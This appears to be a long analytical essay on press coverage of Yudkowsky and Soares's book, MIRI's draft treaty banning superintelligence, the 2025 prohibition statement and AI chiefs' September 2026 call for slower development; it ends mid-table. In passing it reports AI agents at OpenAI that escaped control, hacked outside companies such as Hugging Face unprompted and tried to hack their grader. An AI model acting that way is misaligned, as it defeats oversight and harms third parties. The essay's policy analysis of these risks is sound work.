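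In the online draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each has one vote. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues instead proposed a council led by the United States and China, which could admit other powerful states later. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, inspectors from both countries would have to approve every reported training run. In the online draft, a run is normally approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The change means neither of the two main rivals would have to worry about being outvoted, though other countries might well resent it.

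Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the costs of a treaty in the November paper. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and inspectors would see some sensitive information. A treaty would also hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think racing is worse on that last point too, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence that obeyed them.

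### What readers learned from the reviews

Yudkowsky and Soares put much less work into defending their proposed treaty than their warning about AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks their case into separate claims and identifies two that they argue "far less fully": that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. This partly explains why reviewers discussed the treaty so briefly.

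Ball (2025) reviewed the book for The Spectator, a British conservative magazine, in *The end is nigh*. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for the national-security site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The libertarian magazine Reason ran *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, and the online magazine The Argument ran *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* The Las Vegas Review-Journal ran an excerpt from the Washington Post's review under the title *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* The table compares these five with Transformer's review. All six were selected as examples, so they cannot show how the press as a whole treated the treaty.

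| Review | Space for the treaty | Mechanism described | The danger | The remedy | Another way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, The Spectator | One paragraph of nine | Tracking research, military strikes | Unconvinced | Rejects it | None |
| Reason | Two short paragraphs | Chip limit, research ban, strikes | Rejects it | Rejects it | Regulating misuse, cybersecurity and economic disruption |
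| Transformer | Two paragraphs | Chip limit, publication ban, strikes | Takes it seriously | Wants a stop at some point, doubts these measures | None |
| The Argument | Two sentences, then a short discussion | Accounting for every data centre | Accepts it if anyone succeeds | Wants a ban, doubts it will come | Forbidding companies to build superintelligence |
| Kraus, Lawfare | One sentence | Chip monitoring, research halt | Unproven | Suggests milder measures | Gradual safety work, tighter security |
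| Washington Post excerpt | None | None | Partly convinced | Not discussed | Unnamed "tactics" |

Reason and Transformer described the treaty's terms most fully. Reason's reviewer called them "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and objected to losing a technology that already benefits health and productivity. The review did not mention that the treaty would let people keep using existing AI models. That permission weakens the objection, although the research ban would still prevent people from getting better models.

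Reason's reviewer also rejected the danger, partly on the grounds that language models "have no ability to act in the world". Later events contradicted that claim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

Transformer's reviewer agreed that companies must at some point "stop climbing" until someone knows how to make advanced AI safe, but complained that the book calls for "draconian" measures without explaining why policymakers should choose them over others. That criticism of the book is fair, and Scher and colleagues later supplied much of the missing explanation. They argue, for example, that a five-year halt might be too short, and that tracking only new chips would leave existing ones available for a secret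 project.

The Argument and Lawfare both raised the question of timing. The Argument's reviewer thought it outrageous that anyone was trying to build a superintelligence, but doubted that the world would give up AI's promised wealth without proof that superintelligence was possible, close and uncontrollable. According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to wait for proof, because you would ground a plane with an even chance of crashing before running tests on it. The reviewer agreed that waiting would be too risky if a lab might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but found the book's argument for that possibility its weakest part.

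Kraus also questioned Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption that there will be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Without such a break, engineers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, while job losses, scams and other visible harms built support for regulation. This is a real alternative, but it depends on harms arriving early enough and being small enough to learn from. Kraus does not claim to know that they will, and says even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

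The Argument's reviewer gave readers something to work towards, a promise that a candidate for US president in 2028 could make. No company would be allowed to build a superintelligence, and America would work with other countries to make sure nobody else did. This is close to the treaty that the reviewer doubted would come, but it starts with an election, which voters can influence. The review therefore comes closer than any of the other five to presenting a ban as achievable.

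Some of the most prominent reviews became known for their insults. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Simanaitis (2025) quoted the comparison on his blog and decided to "pass on this particular primer". Book Marks' page on the book reprints the same line among extracts from three reviews, and none of the extracts mentions a treaty. Readers of the page find the claim that "it's not too late to change course" only in the publisher's description.

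Other critics focused on the authors and whom they served. Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, discussed Yudkowsky's fan fiction and influence, and the subheading blamed his fears partly on a "very human obsession with death". The Atlantic titled Adam Becker's review "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", and Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, praised it as scathing. Religion News Service likened an Atlantic article by Becker to Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's argument that some people warn about AI to advertise its power and attract investment.

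This gesture reading resembles Narayanan's suspicion that the 2023 letter would help AI companies. The reading may be right about the warning but is much less plausible about the treaty, which would ban those companies from training their next models.

### Would the treaty start a nuclear war?

Ball made the most serious criticism of the treaty, writing that it "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". The treaty's online draft only partly supports his brief summary of the enforcement plan.

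| Ball's summary | The authors' draft | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers would track "all AI research" | Restricts listed kinds of research and leaves small training runs alone | Overstated |
| They would attack any country doing it | Allows force as a last resort against work aimed at superintelligence, after sanctions and other pressure except in emergencies | Omits the conditions |
| They would trust one another to keep their commitments | Relies on inspectors, chip registers, satellites and whistleblowers | Wrong |
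| China would not object to a US attack on North Korea over AI research | Members agree not to treat a "measured" attack as a provocation | Fair, with good reason for doubt |

Ball was reviewing the book and did not have to study its online supplement. But even in the book, as Reason quotes it, a coalition would destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", so an airstrike is one option among several. He was right that the authors accept some risk of nuclear war, which they justify on the grounds that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

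Ball's worst mistake is to give the impression that the draft overlooks cheating by governments, when most of it deals with catching them. Scher and colleagues assume that China and America will each suspect the other of hiding chips, which is why they want inspectors to find existing chips as well as count new ones.

Parts of the draft should still worry him, though. Any member could attack on "credible evidence" without asking the council, which would review the attack only afterwards. In a crisis, the United States could act on its own intelligence, which was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. If North Korea stayed outside the treaty, it would have made no promise about retaliation.

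How dangerous this would be depends on who joined. If every nuclear power belonged and complied, an attack would fall on a country without nuclear weapons. If a nuclear power stayed out or cheated, members would have to choose between attacking it and letting it carry on. Ball doesn't separate these cases, so he asserts a "huge chance" without showing it. But "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" can't show that the chance is small either, because it isn't known who would join.

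Transformer's reviewer thought the book's repeated talk of bombing hurt its case, when the threat of force implicitly backs every international agreement anyway. Scher and colleagues used milder language in November, writing that countries could escalate to "other means at their disposal". That wording would probably alarm fewer reviewers, but it doesn't rule out an airstrike.

Whether the risk of war is worth taking also depends on how likely extinction is without a treaty. Suppose the race carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and a treaty would halve it. The treaty is then worth having only if it adds less than 5 percentage points of risk from an equally deadly war. If the chance of extinction starts at 90 percent, that limit rises to 45 points. Ball, who finished the book unconvinced that the end was near, would accept very little added risk of war. He could therefore agree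 with Yudkowsky and Soares on the odds of war and still disagree with them about the treaty.

### The nuclear comparison

The Argument's reviewer compared the ban to nuclear non-proliferation treaties, which the book also cites as a precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons and all other members agreed not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

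In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, so by that standard nonproliferation has gone well. The authors note in their online draft that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and that North Korea, a former member, acquired it too. The subtitle of the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026), "How to Re-energize the NPT", suggests that the treaty also needs repair.

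The most serious objection comes from the book's premise. If the book is right, the world would not survive one superintelligence, though it has lived with four extra nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. A treaty with a 2 percent chance of failing each year would have only about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years. For a 90 percent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.35 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect one that low.

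This objection is a stronger argument against confidence that the treaty would work than against the treaty itself. For someone who shares the authors' premise, roughly even odds are far better than near-certain death, and every year gained is a year for safety research. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might fail because some countries stay out or because of secret projects in countries that join.

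There are other reasons to think AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. The five nuclear states gave up nothing they already had when they signed the NPT, whereas the United States and China would give up the most under this treaty. Unlike warheads, advanced AI has commercial uses that could make its owners very rich, so companies and investors would fight the treaty at home. Engineers also know what counts as a bomb, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and they set their limits low for that reason.

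Inspection might also be harder. An inspector can visit a power reactor without learning much about a country's military, but data centres may hold intelligence files and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control generally. The online draft includes secrecy rules for inspectors and different methods for sensitive sites, but it leaves much of the technology for later, so it does not yet solve the problem.

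Some comparisons favour the treaty. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. Great powers have also given up weapons they already had. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most of their intermediate-range missiles, although the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members and its own inspectors, aims to completely eliminate what it bans, as an AI treaty would have to.

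The countries' interests may fit together better than they did over nuclear weapons. A government can want the bomb for itself while wanting nobody else to have it. If its leaders believed a superintelligence would kill their own people as well, they would have no reason to want one, and the race would be an assurance game. But Scher and colleagues say neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger, but offer little evidence for this. The treaty's chances depend more on whether they are right about that than on the details of chip monitoring.

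### Extinction and hope

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI will kill everyone unless people stop its development. Reason's reviewer left out that condition, writing that, according to them, AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines that will "inevitably kill everyone". If they believed that, they would have no reason to propose a treaty. Their title begins with "If", and in a passage that Transformer quotes, they compare AI companies to people in the dark climbing a ladder whose top rung explodes. They write that we die "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains". Ball, though hostile, told his readers about the condition.

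The mistake is understandable given what Yudkowsky had written before. Kraus opens with Yudkowsky's 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and called survival "unattainable". A reviewer who remembered that post, or the notes Yudkowsky added to his TIME essay, could reasonably wonder whether he expected anyone to adopt the treaty.

MIRI's own introduction to the subject was more hopeful by 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2025) lists among its main points that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. A year after the book came out, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked for "all hands on deck". They clearly want readers to believe that the remedy could work. But governments would also have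 to carry it out, and the book's supporters offer less reason to believe that any will.

None of the six reviewers told readers outright that the danger was real and nothing could be done. Ball and the reviewer for Reason gave reasons not to worry, and Kraus suggested other things to try. The Washington Post excerpt in the Las Vegas Review-Journal comes closest to fatalism. It calls the book's predictions terrifying, though "not all equally convincing", and says that "AI is here, and there's no undoing that", but leaves out the treaty. The treaty would leave today's systems running and stop companies from building much stronger ones, which readers could not have learned from the excerpt.

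Transformer's review also ends bleakly, casting Yudkowsky as a Cassandra whom people ignore until it is too late. The reviewer blames the book's prose, however, and a better writer could still make the case. Marcus advises against both extremes in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*: "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

A year later, the news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and promised a reply the next day from the technology critic Paris Marx, who doubts that AI threatens humanity's survival. The editor introduced the pair as two sides of an argument about whether the warnings were overblown. This framing left out people who, like The Argument's reviewer, believed the warnings but doubted the treaty.

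## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the Future of Life Institute released a 30-word statement asking for a similar ban, but not for a treaty. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports building it. The institute's website now dates the press release for the October launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), to 27 March 2026.

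### What the statement leaves out

The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how they would recognise superintelligence before a company had built it. A regulator could go by companies' declared aims, but Meta, for example, could then avoid the ban by renaming its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Testing finished systems would be more reliable but might come too late. Regulators could instead limit the size of training runs, as the book's proposed treaty would, though size is only a rough guide to what a system will be able to do.

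The signatories also don't say what should happen if one country stops and another carries on. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney who signed the statement, added the word "global" when she described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in an article for The Conversation, which Asia Times reprinted.

TIME reported that the organisers kept the text short to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories, and that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought meaningful change would require regulation. The aim, according to a preamble, is to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and well-known people oppose rushing to build superintelligence. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

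In an assurance game, each side holds back only if it expects the others to, so a statement that changes expectations can change behaviour even without enforcement. But the expectations that matter most in this race are those of rival developers and governments. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers and did not expect them to sign, though some of their employees did. TIME named Leo Gao of OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* later reported signatures from researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

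### Famous names in the first reports

Fortune's website carried the AP's story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), as well as Fortune's own report, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025). China Daily republished Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) under a slightly different headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025). Ammon News, in Jordan, ran CNBC's text as *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* were shorter reports.

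The table compares these six reports with TIME's. They are chosen examples again, so the counts apply only to them.

| Report | First signatory named in the text | Conditions for lifting the ban | The 2023 letter | How a ban might come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, for the AP | Prince Harry | Both | Companies ignored it | Stigma, until the US government steps in |
| Nolan, in Fortune | Geoffrey Hinton | Both | Not mentioned | Not discussed |
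| TIME | Steve Wozniak | Both | Missed its goal | Public awareness and regulation |
| Bloomberg, in China Daily | Prince Harry | Scientific consensus only | Earlier calls mentioned, without the result | Not discussed |
| CNBC, in Ammon News | Richard Branson | Both | Not mentioned | Not discussed |
| Semafor | Prince Harry | Neither | Silicon Valley ignored it | Not discussed |
| The Decoder | Geoffrey Hinton | Both | No effect on the industry's pace | Not discussed |

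Only Nolan and The Decoder named a computer scientist first, though Nolan's headline began with Prince Harry. Specialist outlets ran similar headlines, such as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In Fiji, FBC News filed *Prince Harry joins call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) under Entertainment.

Editors could make the same article look quite different with their headlines. A story from the news agency AFP ran in SpaceDaily as *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and in The Jakarta Post as *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

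The organisers have little reason to complain about this, since they left out detail to get more signatures. The range of names is also somewhat relevant to whether a ban is feasible. O'Brien explained that the institute had recruited Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to appeal to Trump's supporters when the White House wanted fewer limits on AI. A ban backed by both Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, probably has a better chance in Congress than one backed only by professors.

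None of the seven reports quotes anyone on how to enforce a ban, although some signatories knew a good deal about enforcing agreements. Hardin's press release lists Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the US National Security Council. Three of the reports mention Admiral Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer, but don't quote him. O'Brien and TIME both quote the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who accused AI companies of wanting to "turn us all into slop junkies".

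O'Brien's AP story came closest to describing a route to a ban. It ends with Tegmark telling him that campaigners needed to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until "the U.S. government just steps in". FBC used much of the same text but stopped earlier, with the rapper will.i.am, so its readers learned who had signed but nothing about what any government might do. A Fox television clip shared by the Future of Life Institute was vaguer still. In it, a speaker warned that AI "could fly off the handle and they couldn't do anything about it", which gives a reason to want a ban without describing one.

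The only precedent that any of the seven reports mentions is the institute's own 2023 letter, and four of them note that it failed. None of those four adds that its signatories wanted governments to act if the labs did not, or that no government tried. Readers could easily conclude that such appeals never work, without learning why the 2023 letter failed.

### Ban, pause or safety requirement

Journalists used several words for the proposed prohibition, sometimes in the same article. CNBC's article, as printed by Ammon News, calls it an "end", then a "pause", then a "ban". The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) uses "pause" after the headline, and Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* later describes a "global slowdown". Free Malaysia Today's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end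 to superintelligence quest* (2025) added a summary about "pausing" to AFP's story. Even the Center for AI Safety, which shares many of the signatories' fears, called it a moratorium.

The choice of word matters because people expect a pause to end. If scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, or the public never wanted it, this ban would be permanent. Under a slowdown, companies could eventually reach superintelligence without meeting either condition.

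Reporters had some excuse, since the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Williams contrasted the statement with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The AP and several other outlets quoted Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's reading is easier to defend, because governments already require such measures for medicines and aircraft. But it leaves out the statement's requirement for public support, under which a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if people did not want it.

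Some reporters changed the ban's conditions. Bloomberg's opening sentence describes a ban until the technology can be "deployed safely", whereas the signatories want to stop companies from developing it. AFP attributed the press release's one-sentence summary to the open letter. In that summary, the ban lasts until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable". It omits the letter's requirement of scientific consensus, leaving it unclear who would decide whether the technology is safe.

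The AP's description of superintelligence as AI "designed to surpass humans at many tasks" was also too loose. Plenty of software on sale in 2025 already did that, so a reader might have thought the signatories wanted to ban existing products. A few lines later, O'Brien quoted the preamble's much stricter definition, which covered "essentially all cognitive tasks".

### What a prohibition could look like

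Scher and colleagues offered their draft treaty in November 2025 as an example of what the prohibition could look like. They think it would have to start early because, once a company had trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, governments would need to control every computer able to run it, as well as every computer able to train another. They therefore set their limit on training below the scale of some models already in use. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, took four or five times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow. The treaty would let people keep using both models but would ban training another on that scale.

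The ban would also have to cover more than the two leading countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America and China stopped and nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. There would be strong controls on misuse, and any further development would take place in one cautious project under global monitoring. These conditions make the phrase "broad scientific consensus" somewhat more specific, but they don't cover public consent, the statement's other condition.

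Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because members would keep their AI chips, a country that withdrew could quickly start training a banned model. If everyone scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose much of the AI it already uses. Their proposal lets members keep the chips and relies on inspectors and the threat of enforcement.

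Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, proposed a smaller first step in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He argued that Britain should prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it globally. A British ban would have some effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work abroad, and the ban would not bind the other leading developers, which are in the United States and China. Browne has worked on nuclear disarmament, so he is the kind of source that the first reports lacked, but he doesn't explain how the coalition would detect a country that broke the ban.

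His main argument is that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument on a page titled *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which answers, "Not if they understand the threat." It gives the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies, because nobody would win a nuclear war.

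The North Korean example supports the opposing argument at least as well. North Korea's leaders understood the danger of nuclear war and built the bomb anyway, since a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them. If the book is right, nobody could own a superintelligence safely in the same way, but neither Browne nor the website gives much evidence that governments will come to believe this.

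The first reports could have mentioned some hopeful precedents. The technology critic Tristan Harris, another signatory, noted that China's president, Xi Jinping, had asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. This shows that the two rivals can agree on limits to AI, but the concession was easy because neither government was eager to let software control its missiles and the agreement didn't provide for inspectors.

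*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty design, also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The speaker warns that such precedents don't prove an AI treaty would be a "super normal thing". The ozone treaty was also easier in one respect because manufacturers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals.

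### The case against the statement

The press release calls instead for "controllable AI tools" that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, and Williams likewise argues that none of the benefits she hopes for requires a superintelligence. This is the signatories' reply to the objection that a ban would hold back progress. The reply works for software such as programs that read medical scans, and Scher and colleagues would explicitly exempt safe uses like these. It works less well for general-purpose models, which also help doctors and scientists and would stop improving under the treaty. Supporters of a ban should admit this drawback, though they can still argue that a ban is justified.

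Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had a more fundamental objection. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, recounts the argument that followed. Ball thought any detailed version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He believed that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which he thought worse than the danger itself. He could have accepted a plain declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he did not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe.

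The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can state a shared value first and work out the policy afterwards. He also asked why even the policy Dean Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised by the complaint about the conditions, which he had assumed were there to win over people like Ball.

Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before demanding a ban. Dean Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. This objection is relevant, though Mowshowitz doubted it, because a country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing. Banning superintelligence gives a country little protection if a neighbour builds one. Tegmark's comparison shows that people can reasonably sign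 before the details are ready, but the details matter more for superintelligence than they did for child labour.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed with Dean Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this inconsistent, because Krishnan did not expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz argued that if Krishnan was right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development for years.

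The draft treaty is evidence against Mowshowitz on that point. Scher and colleagues would stop the largest training runs immediately, however far off superintelligence is, because they don't think anyone can tell when a system is about to become dangerous. They would also restrict a good deal of research. So Dean Ball was right that a serious attempt to carry out the ban would interfere with existing work, and signatories get little warning of this from the statement's wording.

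His case is weaker on unchecked power. Under the November draft, the United States and China would each have a check on the other, and Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers and public reporting to prevent governments from abusing their powers at home. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. But smaller countries would have less protection, and so would researchers whose own governments wanted an excuse to watch them.

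One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. This is a good question about the second condition, because people have often been hostile to inventions they later valued. It is less of a problem for the first, since regulators approve new drugs and aircraft fairly often. The same reader expected the ban to continue until a secret military project or visible progress in China showed that someone had gone ahead anyway. The statement doesn't mention any inspectors to prevent this.

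Others doubted that the statement would lead anywhere. Futurism called it one of several such letters since ChatGPT's release and said it was "an open question" whether it had "any bite". The Marketing AI Institute, which trains marketers to use AI, asked whether a ban was "realistic, or even helpful". Mowshowitz partly blamed this weariness on the 2023 letter, which he had welcomed at the time. He now thinks critics have used it "as a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, by assuming that they all want an immediate pause. The Decoder's phrase "The AI Pause group" is a mild example of this assumption.

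### From a treaty to a slower pace

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, called for a treaty in an essay for the online magazine Persuasion. Some aggregators credited the essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, possibly because Persuasion publishes his column and was advertising an online discussion with him at the top of the same page. The mistake matters a little because Fukuyama would have been a well-known outsider taking up the cause, while Miotti runs an organisation that campaigns for it.

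Like Browne, Miotti (2026) argues from national interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. The subheading is "No country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity." The headline also specifies a treaty as the way for countries to bring about the ban, which the October statement had left open.

Some comments in Persuasion were about verification. One reader expected computers of the same size and power consumption to become ten times as capable within a few years, so that nobody outside a building could detect what the scientists inside were doing. "Get real!" the reader added. Scher and colleagues agree that watching from outside is not enough, so they want inspectors to have physical access to the chips. They would also count chips by computing power, so a chip ten times as capable would count as ten times the hardware. The reader also raised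 better algorithms, which is a harder point to answer because Scher and colleagues accept that, without limits on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those.

Another reader called the treaty "much needed" but suspected that it would come about only if the superintelligent AIs allowed it. This may have been a joke. If the reader was serious, the comment is close to fatalism, even though the same reader had just praised an essay offering a way out.

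Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long rejected such demands by comparing AI to jet aircraft. He argues that nobody in the 1920s could have worked out how to make a passenger jet safe, because nobody had yet invented the jet engine. Engineers made jets reliable by building and improving them, and he expects engineers to do the same with AI.

The comparison with aircraft is reassuring only if people survive the early failures. Engineers learned a great deal from crashes, but Miotti worries about an accident that would leave nobody to learn from it. Browne prefers to compare AI with the first atomic bomb. Before the Trinity test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne writes that AI scientists have no such calculation. LeCun would presumably answer that they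 can't calculate the risks of a machine nobody has designed, but that is also a reason to be cautious about building it.

By July, the proposals in the news had become milder. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, and that the group believed people could not prevent it for good but could slow it down until the world was ready. Like the October statement, this proposal would put off superintelligence for a time. The AI Futures Project gave a target date, which is easier for a reporter to explain and for a government to plan around. The statement's signatories instead gave conditions, which would still protect people if the safety research took longer than expected.

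Later that month, employees of the leading companies asked Washington to help develop the tools for pacing AI. Fortune (2026) distinguished this request from a pause, reporting that the employees were not asking any company to slow down at the moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told the magazine, "they don't want a pause".

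## September 2026: AI company leaders ask for a slower pace

The heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace two months after their employees had asked for the tools to slow the race. Over the summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI had attacked outside computers without being told to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reported on the South African site IT-Online that Coxon had accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

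A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Axios covered it that day in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), which said the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon but would have much the same effect.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gave a timeline the next morning. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose AI company was now called SpaceXAI, quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

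The four men agreed to less than "hit the brakes" implies. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk's three-word statement contained no commitment, and Hassabis only endorsed a direction. None of the statements Axios quoted specified a speed or a date. Berkowitz wrote that "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves", but also told readers to wait and see whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

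Axios also got Musk's history wrong. Berkowitz wrote that Musk "had pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown", but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, and Axios had named him in its headline about it. Berkowitz may have meant calls from within the industry, such as the employees' statement in July. Still, a reader who did not remember the 2023 letter would have thought Musk was supporting a slowdown for the first time.

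### What Amodei asked for

In an earlier essay, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In September, he argued for a slower pace. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

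His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He described agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

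Both Axios reports shortened this to a takeover as soon as six months away. Berkowitz quoted the full range further down in Saturday's report but gave only the early end in Sunday's. The shortened version affects how readers see the remedy as well as the danger, because a treaty that takes two years to negotiate seems useless against a takeover expected in March.

Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said how to use the time. He compares studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

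This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted governments to use the time to set up regulators and outside audits. Three years later, Amodei's first step was to let outside evaluators in, and people immediately disputed who was independent enough. Some of that work could have started in 2023, whatever the models were like.

The essay also ranks the agreements that democracies might reach with rival states. Huamani and Chan (2026) describe the ranking in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, for the Associated Press (AP). The table lists the agreements from easiest to hardest. Its last column is an inference from their terms about what inspectors would probably need to see.

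| Agreement | What it would cover | What inspectors would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | Making biological weapons with AI, or letting users do so | Whether developers block those uses |
| Tests before release | Risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, perhaps through a global standards body | Finished models and their test results |
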